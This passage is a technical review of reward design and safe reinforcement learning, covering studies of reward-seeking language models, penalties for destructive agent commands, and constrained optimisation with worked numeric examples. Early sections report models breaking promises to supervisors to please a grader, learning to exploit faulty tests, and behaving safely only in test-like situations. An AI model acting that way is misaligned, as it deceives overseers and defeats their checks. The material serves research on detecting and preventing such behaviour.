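Researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. They trained one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies a coding task that required a restricted tool. Each copy first had to promise a supervisor not to use the tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

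| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents give the grader and the leadership conflicting preferences because, in preliminary experiments that described only one party's preference, models often assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to please its users. In the final design, the model had to side with one party, and the late version mostly sided with the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

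These results are good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward, since a fixed habit of keeping promises wouldn't produce a swing from 9% to 87%. On coding style, which has no right answer, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average over the training run, while its preferences between other parties changed comparatively little.

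The study doesn't refute all of Turner's position, because a model that breaks a promise to finish a task isn't tampering with its reward signal. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to get something else. Both sets of documents described a grader, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would do without one. The researchers argue that nothing would then tie its behaviour to what its developers want, which is plausible but untested here.

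### Effects on behaviour that nobody penalised

Some of the clearest evidence that training on a narrow task changes behaviour on other tasks comes from training with rewards. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model to maximise its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. The model learned to betray its partner, and it also became more selfish in other tests, such as the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money.

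Training may reinforce the reasoning behind an action as well as the action itself. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers prompted a model to exploit faulty tests, kept only the answers that didn't, and trained the model on those answers without the prompt. The model still became more likely to exploit tests. In about a third of the training examples, the model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to pass the tests, so training may have strengthened that intention even though none of the answers exploited them. If so, an automatic check that penalises only bad final actions would not detect the problem.

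The instructions a model receives during training also affect which behaviours spread to other situations. Højmark and colleagues review several studies in which telling a model that exploiting a loophole was acceptable partly prevented wider misbehaviour. The loophole and its reward were the same with or without the instruction, so the size of the reward alone can't easily explain the difference. It is easier to explain if training strengthens whatever the model was computing when it acted.

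Direct evidence on training against bad behaviour is more limited. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training generalised significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. They suggest that the training may only change a model's beliefs about what graders reward in particular settings. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 study of four controlled environments, found that models could learn to appear safe only in test-like situations. It also reports that, in some cases, the ordinary performance score held steady or improved while models used the hidden shortcut more often.

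### Penalising destructive commands

Li and Shi's method, RLVP, penalises a language-model agent for actions that a program can check. After each action, the program checks it against a list of rules, using the state of the system before the action. If the action breaks a rule, such as by deleting a directory tree or changing a file without reading it first, the penalty applies to the text of that action. The agent also earns a small credit for required steps and a separate reward for completing the task. The training code normalises the two signals separately, for the reasons given earlier in the discussion of group normalisation.

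Agents that received only the task reward broke at least one rule in nearly every episode on invented system-administration and customer-service tasks. With the penalty, violations fell almost to zero, and the agents still completed most tasks. The result held for models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on TerminalBench, where agents run real commands in isolated containers. They averaged five runs of each version:

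| | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in task completion is within the variation between runs. Violations fell by more than 80% while the agent took more productive actions, so it didn't avoid violations by stopping work.

Li and Shi derive four design rules from their experiments:

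1. Penalise specific, checkable actions and never a lack of progress, since an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the task reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes tries the correct action, using a few demonstrations if necessary, and that it can't game the check.

One experiment shows why demonstrations can be necessary. An agent had to request access before it could change a protected file. Rewarding the request had no effect because the agent never made one. After a single demonstration, the agent learned to complete the task every time.

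### When the penalty is the only reward

The second rule is based on an experiment in mathematical theorem proving. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a penalty for each proof step that produced an error, and no other reward. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. An agent that attempts nothing makes no errors and scores 0, the highest possible return, so attempting nothing was the best policy under that reward function. Similarly, a car penalised for crashing but not rewarded for driving does best by staying parked. Three other versions, which rewarded progress and had no penalty, did not collapse in any run. Combining the penalty with a credit for good steps prevented the collapse in only one run in three.

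Inaction also appeared in an airline customer-service test, where training rewards depend on doing what the customer wants within the airline's policy. General rules about the order of actions, such as confirming before making a change, were largely unrelated to this goal. The agent learned to obey them by avoiding the risky actions altogether, and its task performance collapsed within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures removed the problem, but agents trained with them never did better on average than agents trained on the task reward alone.

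The first design rule needs care because many crashes result from a failure to act, such as not braking, rather than from a forbidden action. Li and Shi's rules handle a missing step by penalising the action that should have come after it, such as submitting a change without testing it. A crash penalty similarly penalises the collision that follows a failure to brake, so neither approach has to penalise waiting.

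### How far the RLVP results reach

The TerminalBench result shows that a penalty can suppress listed actions. It provides little evidence about destructive actions that aren't on the list, because the violation count covers the same kinds of action that the penalty targets. For example, an agent that has learned not to run a delete command could still destroy a file by overwriting it, and this might not count as a violation.

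The remaining rate of 0.66 violations per episode, or about two every three episodes, is also high for a catastrophe. It might be tolerable for minor breaches of procedure, but it would be disastrous if each violation deleted a customer's database.

The experiments also provide little evidence about agents that gain by causing harm. The method covers rules that an agent can break or obey without affecting whether it completes the task, whereas a crash penalty often has to outweigh a real advantage. On TerminalBench, the model rarely completed a task, so it had few chances to benefit from a destructive shortcut. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test more capable models. They also disclose that a coding agent carried out the planning, experiments and writing under their spoken direction, which makes independent replication especially useful.

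### A test with new harms and no penalty

A designer can use the earlier table of predictions to find out what an agent has learned. For the server agent, the test could run as follows:

1. **Hold out whole kinds of harm.** Penalise deleting files and dropping databases in training, and save overwriting a backup, locking out a user and sending private data to a stranger for the test. New tasks that involve only the penalised commands don't test a new kind of harm.

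2. **Measure harm without using the penalty's detector.** Compare the files, accounts and sent messages before and after each run. A language model can help to find suspicious runs even if it is too unreliable to supply rewards. In the airline test, the agent's criticism of its own attempts predicted failures far better than the written rules did, but training on that criticism drove performance to zero.

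3. **Train a comparison agent without the penalty.** If both agents cause the held-out harms equally often, the avoidance hasn't carried over. A second useful comparison is an agent trained where the harmful shortcut doesn't exist, which is the baseline in *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of methods for preventing reward hacking.

4. **Give the agent a reason to cause harm.** Each test should offer a harmful shortcut and a slower safe route, since an agent with nothing to gain may avoid harm whatever it has learned. Test familiar and held-out harms, each with and without a possible penalty. Telling a 4% harm rate from a 2% one takes more than 1,000 runs in each condition.

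5. **Make the absence of a penalty believable.** An agent that expects a penalty will behave as it did in training. Simply telling a language model that nobody is checking may not work, because it may treat the statement as a test. In one of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues publish, a model sides with users because it expects graders to reward that choice. Training on fictional documents is an alternative, but it requires access to the model's weights. In a simulator, the designer can switch off a visible sensor, but only during the test. If the sensor is sometimes off in training, the agent may learn to exploit its absence, as in Absent Supervisor.

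6. **Include harmless lookalikes and harmful inaction.** Ask the agent to delete a temporary file, and give it a disk that will fail unless it acts. Record safe completions, harmful actions and runs in which it did nothing as separate results, because an agent that never acts would otherwise look perfectly safe.

7. **Read some of the successful runs.** In another of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, an agent scores well on safety if it doesn't evade a square that can shut it down. One untrained model got an excellent score because it mistook the square for an item to collect and walked straight into it. Çağatan and Zhao found the mistake only by inspecting its runs.

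8. **Replace each held-out harm after using it to change the training.** Once the designer has added a penalty for overwriting backups, an agent that leaves backups alone no longer provides evidence about harms it hasn't met.

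## Deciding when to add constraints, risk measures or blocking

A crash penalty reduces the agent's reward each time it crashes. Many designers instead want the agent to collect as much reward as it can within a set limit, such as a maximum crash rate. This is called a constrained problem, and it may have a solution that no fixed penalty would produce.

### One limit and two policies

Suppose a delivery robot has two policies to choose from. The fast one earns an average reward of 10 per episode and crashes in 10% of episodes. The slow one earns 6 and crashes in 1%. The designer accepts a crash rate of up to 5%.

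The fast policy breaks the limit. The slow policy respects it, but the robot can earn more by choosing between the two at random before each episode. If it chooses the fast policy with probability m, its crash rate is

0.10m + 0.01(1 − m)

This reaches 5% when m = 0.04/0.09, or about 44%. The best permitted mixture therefore uses the fast policy 44% of the time and earns 0.444 × 10 + 0.556 × 6 = 7.78.

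With a fixed penalty K, the fast policy has a return of 10 − 0.10K and the slow policy 6 − 0.01K. These are equal at K = 4/0.09, or about 44.4. The fast policy is better when K is below that value, and the slow policy is better when K is above it. At that value, every mixture of the two has the same return, so the agent has no reason to prefer the permitted mixture to using the fast policy every time.

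A fixed penalty may work better if the robot has more policies, such as a medium policy that crashes in exactly 5% of episodes.

| Medium policy earns | Penalties that make it the best policy | Best permitted choice |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 30 to 62.5 | The medium policy, earning 8.5 |
| 7.5 | None | The mixture of fast and slow, earning 7.78 |

In the first case, the designer can choose from a wide range of penalties and doesn't need a constrained method. But to tell which case applies, the designer has to know how much reward each policy earns and how often it crashes, and this is usually unknown before training.

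### Adjusting the penalty during training

To set a limit on crashes, the designer has to keep them separate from the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki do this with a cost of 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else. The expected total cost of an episode then equals the probability of a crash, but only if the cost isn't discounted. At γ = 0.99, a crash on step 500 would count as less than 0.01, so a policy that always crashed on that step would appear to meet a 5% limit.

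The training program can then replace the fixed penalty K with an adjustable one, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. After each batch of episodes, it compares the crash rate with the limit:

new λ = λ + step size × (crash rate − limit)

If the result is negative, the program sets λ to 0. The penalty therefore rises when the agent crashes too often and falls when it is more cautious than necessary.

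For the robot with two policies, suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 20, and the agent immediately finds the best policy for each new λ. It starts with the fast policy, whose crash rate is 5 percentage points above the limit, so each update adds 1 to λ. After 45 updates, λ is 45 and the slow policy becomes the better one. Its crash rate is 4 points below the limit, so the next update lowers λ to 44.2, and the agent goes back to the fast policy. From then on, the updates repeat in a cycle of nine, four with the fast policy and five with the slow one. The robot uses the fast policy 44% of the time, and its average crash rate is 5%.

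However, the agent always follows one policy or the other. If the designer stops training and keeps the latest version, the robot will crash in either 10% or 1% of episodes. To get the mixture, the designer has to save both versions and choose between them at random.

The multiplier also measures how quickly the best permitted return falls as the limit tightens. Here it stays close to 44.4, so tightening the limit from 5% to 4% would lower that return by about 0.44 per episode.

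The agent needs time to respond to each change in λ. Belouadah and colleagues describe this well-known lag as causing unsafe behaviour while λ is small and too much caution once it has grown large. Their method, CSPO, adds a correction to λ whenever the estimated cost is over the limit. The correction is larger when changes in the policy have little effect on the cost. It disappears once the agent is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

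Very low limits are also difficult because most batches contain no crashes. If the limit is one crash in a million episodes and each batch contains 1,000 episodes, almost every batch is crash-free and lowers λ slightly. When a batch does contain one crash, its measured rate is 1,000 times the limit, and λ jumps back up.

### The limit applies to the average

A 5% limit allows a crash in one episode out of 20. It also allows the robot to take a 10% risk on some trips as long as it takes a 1% risk on enough others, which may be unacceptable to the people it meets on the risky trips.

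The average can be even more misleading when costs build up over an episode. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step spent too close to a person, and the limit is an average of 25 per episode. An agent with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half meets the limit exactly.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) reports a similar result in a simulated driving task. An agent with a limit on its average cost stayed slightly below that limit on average but often exceeded it in individual episodes, sometimes by more than a factor of two. The researchers then constrained only the average amount by which episodes exceeded the limit, so that a low-cost episode could no longer offset a high-cost one. The new agent exceeded the limit less often and by less, and gave up relatively little reward.

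This change makes no difference if the only cost is 1 for a crash. With a budget of 0, the average cost above the budget is still the crash probability. The change matters when costs build up or when some crashes are worse than others.

### The argument against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement must be met. Their argument covers deep learning in general, and their simplest counterexample doesn't involve an agent.

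A designer can choose any setting x from 0 to π/2, and wants to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best permitted setting is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.87. With a fixed penalty c, the designer instead minimises

cos x + c sin x

This sum rises to a peak inside the range and is lowest at one of the ends. If c is below 1, the lowest point is x = π/2, where sin x is 1, which exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the lowest point is x = 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is 1, which is more cautious than necessary. No value of c makes π/6 the lowest point, and the medium policy that earned 7.5 had the same problem.

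The researchers also object to the amount of training needed to tune a penalty. In one example, they wanted a neural network to use half of its possible connections. They needed seven full training runs with different penalties to get within one percentage point of that target, whereas a constrained method can reach it in one run.

Their third objection is about accountability, because a penalty can hide a change to the safety requirement. Lowering the penalty may have the same effect as relaxing a stated limit from 1% to 5%, but it looks like routine tuning. The driving researchers who adjusted their rewards until the agent drove satisfactorily could have relaxed their safety requirements this way without noticing.

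Ramirez and colleagues accept that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model may meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data. Even in the cosine example, the adjustable multiplier reached the right setting only with a more elaborate update rule that damps its swings.

### Why reinforcement learning has no duality gap

This counterexample seems to contradict a 2019 result by Paternain and colleagues, who proved that constrained reinforcement learning has no "duality gap" as long as at least one policy stays within the limits with room to spare.

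To see what this means, take the robot with two policies and calculate the following for each:

return − λ × (crash rate − limit)

The fast policy scores 10 − 0.05λ and the slow one scores 6 + 0.04λ. For any λ, the higher of these scores is at least as large as the best return possible within the limit. The designer looks for the λ that minimizes the higher score, which is 44.4, where both policies score 7.78. The best permitted mixture also earns 7.78, so the duality gap, which is the difference between these two numbers, is zero.

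The gap closes because the robot can mix policies and the limit applies to the average. With mixing in the cosine example, the designer could use x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half. Sin x would then average 0.5, as required, and cos x would also average 0.5. Lower is better here, so this beats the 0.87 from the best single permitted setting. Ramirez and colleagues' counterexample depends on the designer using a single setting throughout.

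Mixing policies isn't always acceptable. If a regulator requires a crash risk of at most 5% on every trip, the robot can't use the fast policy. If a medium policy earns 7.5, the best permitted return is 7.5, but the calculation with λ still gives 7.78, a gap of 0.28.

Even when the gap is zero, finding the right λ doesn't guarantee the right policy. At λ = 44.4, the fast policy scores as well as the permitted mixture but crashes twice as often as the limit allows. This counterexample doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows that a designer can find the best permitted return by adjusting the penalty. Training with a fixed penalty may still not produce a policy that earns that return.

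### The case for a single reward

Constraints would be unnecessary if reward could express every goal. The idea that it can is called the reward hypothesis. In the version by Sutton and Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single reward.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that a single reward is enough to solve tasks safely if the designer replaces the reward for unsafe events with the Minmax penalty. This penalty is meant to minimise the chance of a crash, so they don't claim that it finds the best policy with a crash rate of 5%.

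Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared the learned penalty with constrained methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the task they used, a robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards. In the original version, touching a hazard has a cost, but every episode continues for 1,000 steps. They explain in the notes to their code that they modified the task so that episodes could end as soon as the robot reached an unsafe state.

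| Version of the task | Limit for constrained methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First contact ends the episode | 0 | The constrained agents earned high returns but failed often. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often and earned less. |
| Episode always lasts 1,000 steps | 25 | The agent with the learned penalty was safer during training, but it struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. |

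In the modified task, both constrained methods, CPO and a version of TRPO with an adjustable multiplier, learned risky policies that collected reward quickly and often ended in a collision.

The Minmax theory covers tasks like the modified one, so the first row is a fair test of the theory but doesn't show that the penalty works in general. The second row suggests that it doesn't, at least when the agent can touch a hazard and carry on. The researchers also tried a limit of 25 in the modified task. That comparison is less useful, because if a contact adds 1 to the cost and ends the episode, the cost can never reach the limit.

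A limit of 0 should be strict, since λ can rise after a crash but never fall. The constrained agents therefore probably failed because of training, not because of how the goal was stated. The number of runs is also unclear, since the paper reports ten but the code notes list only three random seeds.

Other researchers have found the same weakness in constrained methods. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that most of these methods were designed for limits that allow some violations. When the limit is strict, they either violate it or meet it but perform the task extremely poorly.

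### The case for separating reward and safety

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduces Safety Gym and proposes constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements. It raises two objections to crash penalties.

One problem with penalties is that a designer can't convert a safety requirement into the correct penalty and check it before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Calculating the indifference point helps, but it doesn't show which policy training will find. For the robot with two policies, a penalty of 44 leads to a crash rate of 10% and a penalty of 45 leads to 1%, which the designer can't predict without knowing both policies.

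They also object that a penalty can make the final policy safe without making the agent safe during training. This is true, but stating the requirement as a constraint doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the standard framework for constrained problems describes which policies are permitted, but not how to explore without breaking the limits.

One criticism of constraints is that they only move the problem from the reward to the costs, which the designer still has to specify correctly. A crash sensor that fails in the dark, for example, would mislead a constrained agent just as it would one with a fixed penalty. Ray and colleagues reply that people can help to train the cost function, and that a cost is more likely than a reward to carry over to new tasks. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling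 one product may be useless for another. They present the claim about new tasks as a conjecture, but it would be a practical advantage even if a single reward could express the same goal.

### Measuring the worst outcomes

Some designers care less about the average outcome than about how bad the worst ones are. A common measure for this is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes, or whatever share the designer chooses.

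Suppose option A earns 10 with 99% probability and −100 otherwise, and option B always earns 7. The ordinary mean of A is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so it favours A. The worst 5% of A's outcomes consist of the 1% that earn −100 and another 4% that earn 10. Their mean is

(1 × (−100) + 4 × 10)/5 = −12

The worst 5% of B's outcomes all earn 7, so this measure favours B.

| Outcomes included | A | B |
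|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | −100 | 7 |
| Worst 5% | −12 | 7 |
| Worst 10% | −1 | 7 |
| Worst 50% | 7.8 | 7 |
| All | 8.9 | 7 |

The designer could also get the agent to choose B by changing the reward. If the bad outcome earned less than −290 instead of −100, A's ordinary mean would fall below 7. Averaging only the worst 5% of A's outcomes gives A the same value as keeping the ordinary mean and replacing −100 with −2,190.

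A designer who uses a risk measure therefore still has to decide how bad a crash is. If the chance of the bad outcome fell from 1% to 0.01%, the mean of A's worst 5% would be 9.78, and A would score higher on this measure. The designer would have to include a smaller share of outcomes or make the crash reward more negative to keep the agent away from this rarer crash. Training on only the worst 5% of episodes also makes little use of the other 95%.

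Other risk measures can miss crashes. Variance measures how much the return changes between episodes, so a car that crashes in the same way on every trip has zero variance. Looking only at the worst possible outcome doesn't help if every policy has some chance of crashing, because all policies then share the same worst outcome. Geibel and Wysotzki found both problems in a grid world, where heading straight for a crash produced no more variance than heading straight for the goal. They preferred to limit the crash probability directly.

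### Goals that no reward can express

Changing −100 to −300 reproduces the worst-5% measure's choice between A and B, but no reward function reproduces all of the measure's choices. Suppose option C earns 4 with 2.5% probability and 10 otherwise. The mean of its worst 5% is (4 + 10)/2 = 7, the same as for B. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between B and C, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of 1.25% that earn 4 and 3.75% that earn 7, with a mean of 6.25. The measure therefore ranks the coin toss below both B and C.

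An expected reward can't do this. If the rewards assigned to the outcomes 4, 7 and 10 give B and C the same expected reward, the coin toss has that expected reward too. The worst-5% measure therefore can't be the expected value of any reward on these outcomes, which contradicts the strict form of the reward hypothesis.

The robot with a 5% limit is another counterexample. In a problem with discounted rewards and finitely many states and actions, every reward function has at least one optimal policy that makes no random choices. So if the only solution to a constrained problem is a random mixture, no reward function can make that mixture better than every other policy.

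A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the designer only needs good behaviour in one particular task, and a suitable penalty is often enough for that. The impossibility results don't contradict this.

Goals of this kind can also require memory. Moghimi and Ávila Pires cite a proof by Marthe and colleagues (2023) that, for almost all functions of the total return, an agent can't always maximise the function's expected value by looking only at the current state. An agent with a cost budget of 25, for example, should behave differently if it has already used 24 of it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore give the agent a running total of its rewards and costs. They also make the budget an input, so the designer can change it after training.

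### Results with newer constrained methods

Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested their method on 22 simulated robot tasks. It did at least as well as existing methods on all six speed-limit tasks, and much better on all 16 navigation tasks. The result is notable because the benchmark scores agents on average cost, which the older methods were designed to limit.

Two other methods try to make training more stable. CSPO returned to the permitted range faster than earlier multiplier methods and kept more of the task reward. *SafeMPO* (Mattick et al., 2026) first calculates an improved set of action choices that is guaranteed to move towards the limit, then trains the network to copy it. Mattick et al. report that training was more stable early on, before the agent had learned where the limits are. Even their simplest algorithm matched or beat highly tuned alternatives.

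These results are encouraging, but the remaining crash rates can be very high. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used a model that interprets images to warn of danger ahead, and added its warnings to the cost that controls the multiplier. On one set of driving scenes that they hadn't used in training, the catastrophe rate fell from 41% to 26%, which is still far from safe. They saw no such improvement on the easy or hard sets, and they attribute the failure on the hard set to how the multiplier adjusted. All five existing constrained methods they tested failed at least one of their requirements.

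### Preventing the first crash

If each update in the example with the adjustable multiplier uses 100 episodes, the robot crashes about 450 times before λ is large enough to make it slow down. A larger step size would reduce this number, but λ would still start to rise only after the robot had crashed. Fixed penalties and risk measures have the same limitation. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) note in *Safe-support Q-learning* that most safe reinforcement learning methods still allow agents to visit unsafe states during training.

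*Embedding Safety into RL* presents C-TRPO, an algorithm that considers only policies within the limit at each update and is meant to respect the limit throughout training. In experiments, it reduced violations of the limit. But the limit is on expected cost, so a 5% limit would still permit crashes from the first day. Ruling out all crashes would require identifying which policies never crash before the agent had tried any of them.

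Preventing the first crash requires information about danger that doesn't come from the agent's own crashes.

#### Blocking actions

A separate program can check each action before the agent carries it out and replace any dangerous action with a safe one. In the Atari games, a person blocked catastrophic actions by hand, and the planner in the 2016 driving proposal applied fixed rules for a similar purpose.

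The program has to detect danger while a safe action is still available. For a car, that means detecting a wall ahead and calculating the stopping distance on the current road surface. Errors add up during training because an untrained agent often tries dangerous actions. If it attempts 10,000 of them and the program misses one in 1,000, about ten will get through.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) try to guarantee safety by first training a backup policy to maximize the set of states from which it can keep the system safe. They then train the main policy with a layer that changes its actions whenever necessary to stay within that set. The guarantee holds in tasks described by up to ten numbers, such as the position and speed of a small drone, where earlier methods of this kind struggle. A car that sees through cameras has a far larger input, so this result doesn't show that the method would work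 there.

Blocking also affects what the agent learns. If the program stops the car every time the agent steers it at a wall, and the training data records only that the car stopped safely, the agent may learn that driving at walls is harmless. It could then crash without the blocking program. The designer can penalise blocked attempts, keep the blocking program running after training, or both.

#### Simulation

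A simulator lets the agent have its first crashes where they do no damage. How well this works depends on how closely the simulation matches reality. If the simulated brakes are better than the real ones, the agent will learn to brake too late and may crash on its first day of real use. Ray and colleagues expected simulation to be especially difficult for tasks that involve people or very complex systems.

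One precaution is to vary the simulator's settings, such as friction and weight, so the agent learns to cope with a range of conditions. On its own, this can still produce unsafe behaviour, because an agent may do well on average but badly under a few settings. *SPiDR* also includes uncertainty about the real system in the safety limit, so the agent must be more cautious where the simulations disagree. Its guarantee can't cover a hazard missing from all the simulations, such as a loose plank.

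#### Prior knowledge

If the designer already has a safe, cautious policy, the agent can start from it. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) train an agent that explores where its model of the environment predicts it can gain reward, and returns to the cautious policy when the model's predictions don't rule out danger. They prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning and eventually finds the best policy. The cautious policy can come from past data or a simulator. It can perform poorly at the task as long as it is safe in any state where the agent may need to return to it.

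Lim and colleagues use a safe policy to collect all the training data, and the agent learns from that data without exploring on its own. Their method assumes this policy never leaves the safe states. If that assumption is wrong, the agent has no other protection.

*Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that avoids a large penalty it has never received. The agent starts with a range of beliefs about how its environment might work and updates them as it learns. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its initial beliefs include the possibility that some actions lead to a very large negative reward. Once it is used to high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar plans that might have that result. It hands control to a safe mentor whenever its predicted return falls too low. The results are proofs about an idealised agent, and they assume that the mentor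 is safe.

### Choosing a method

The table below is a starting point. The methods can be combined, and an agent with a blocking program often needs a crash penalty as well.

| Situation | Method | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in training do no damage, and a known trade-off between crashes and reward is acceptable | Fixed penalty | A value of K above the threshold, and a check of the crash rate it accepts |
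| The average crash rate must stay below a stated limit | Adjustable multiplier | A separate crash cost, enough crashes to measure the rate, and a test of the version that will be used |
| Every trip must meet the limit | A single policy that meets it, with no mixing | Separate crash rates for different kinds of trip |
| Costs build up, or some crashes are much worse than others | Limit on cost above a budget, or on the mean of the worst outcomes | A running total of costs, and a decision about how much of the worst to include |
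| The acceptable crash rate is too low to measure directly | Limit on near misses, or blocking | Evidence of how often near misses become crashes, or a reliable test for dangerous actions |
| No real crash is acceptable, and a good simulator exists | Simulation first, then blocking in real use | Varied simulations, and a safety margin for what they get wrong |
| No real crash is acceptable, and a safe policy exists | Exploration that can return to the safe policy | Evidence that the policy works from every state where the agent may need it |
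| No real crash is acceptable, and none of these is available | No training on the real system | A simulator, a safe policy or a reliable blocking program before training starts |
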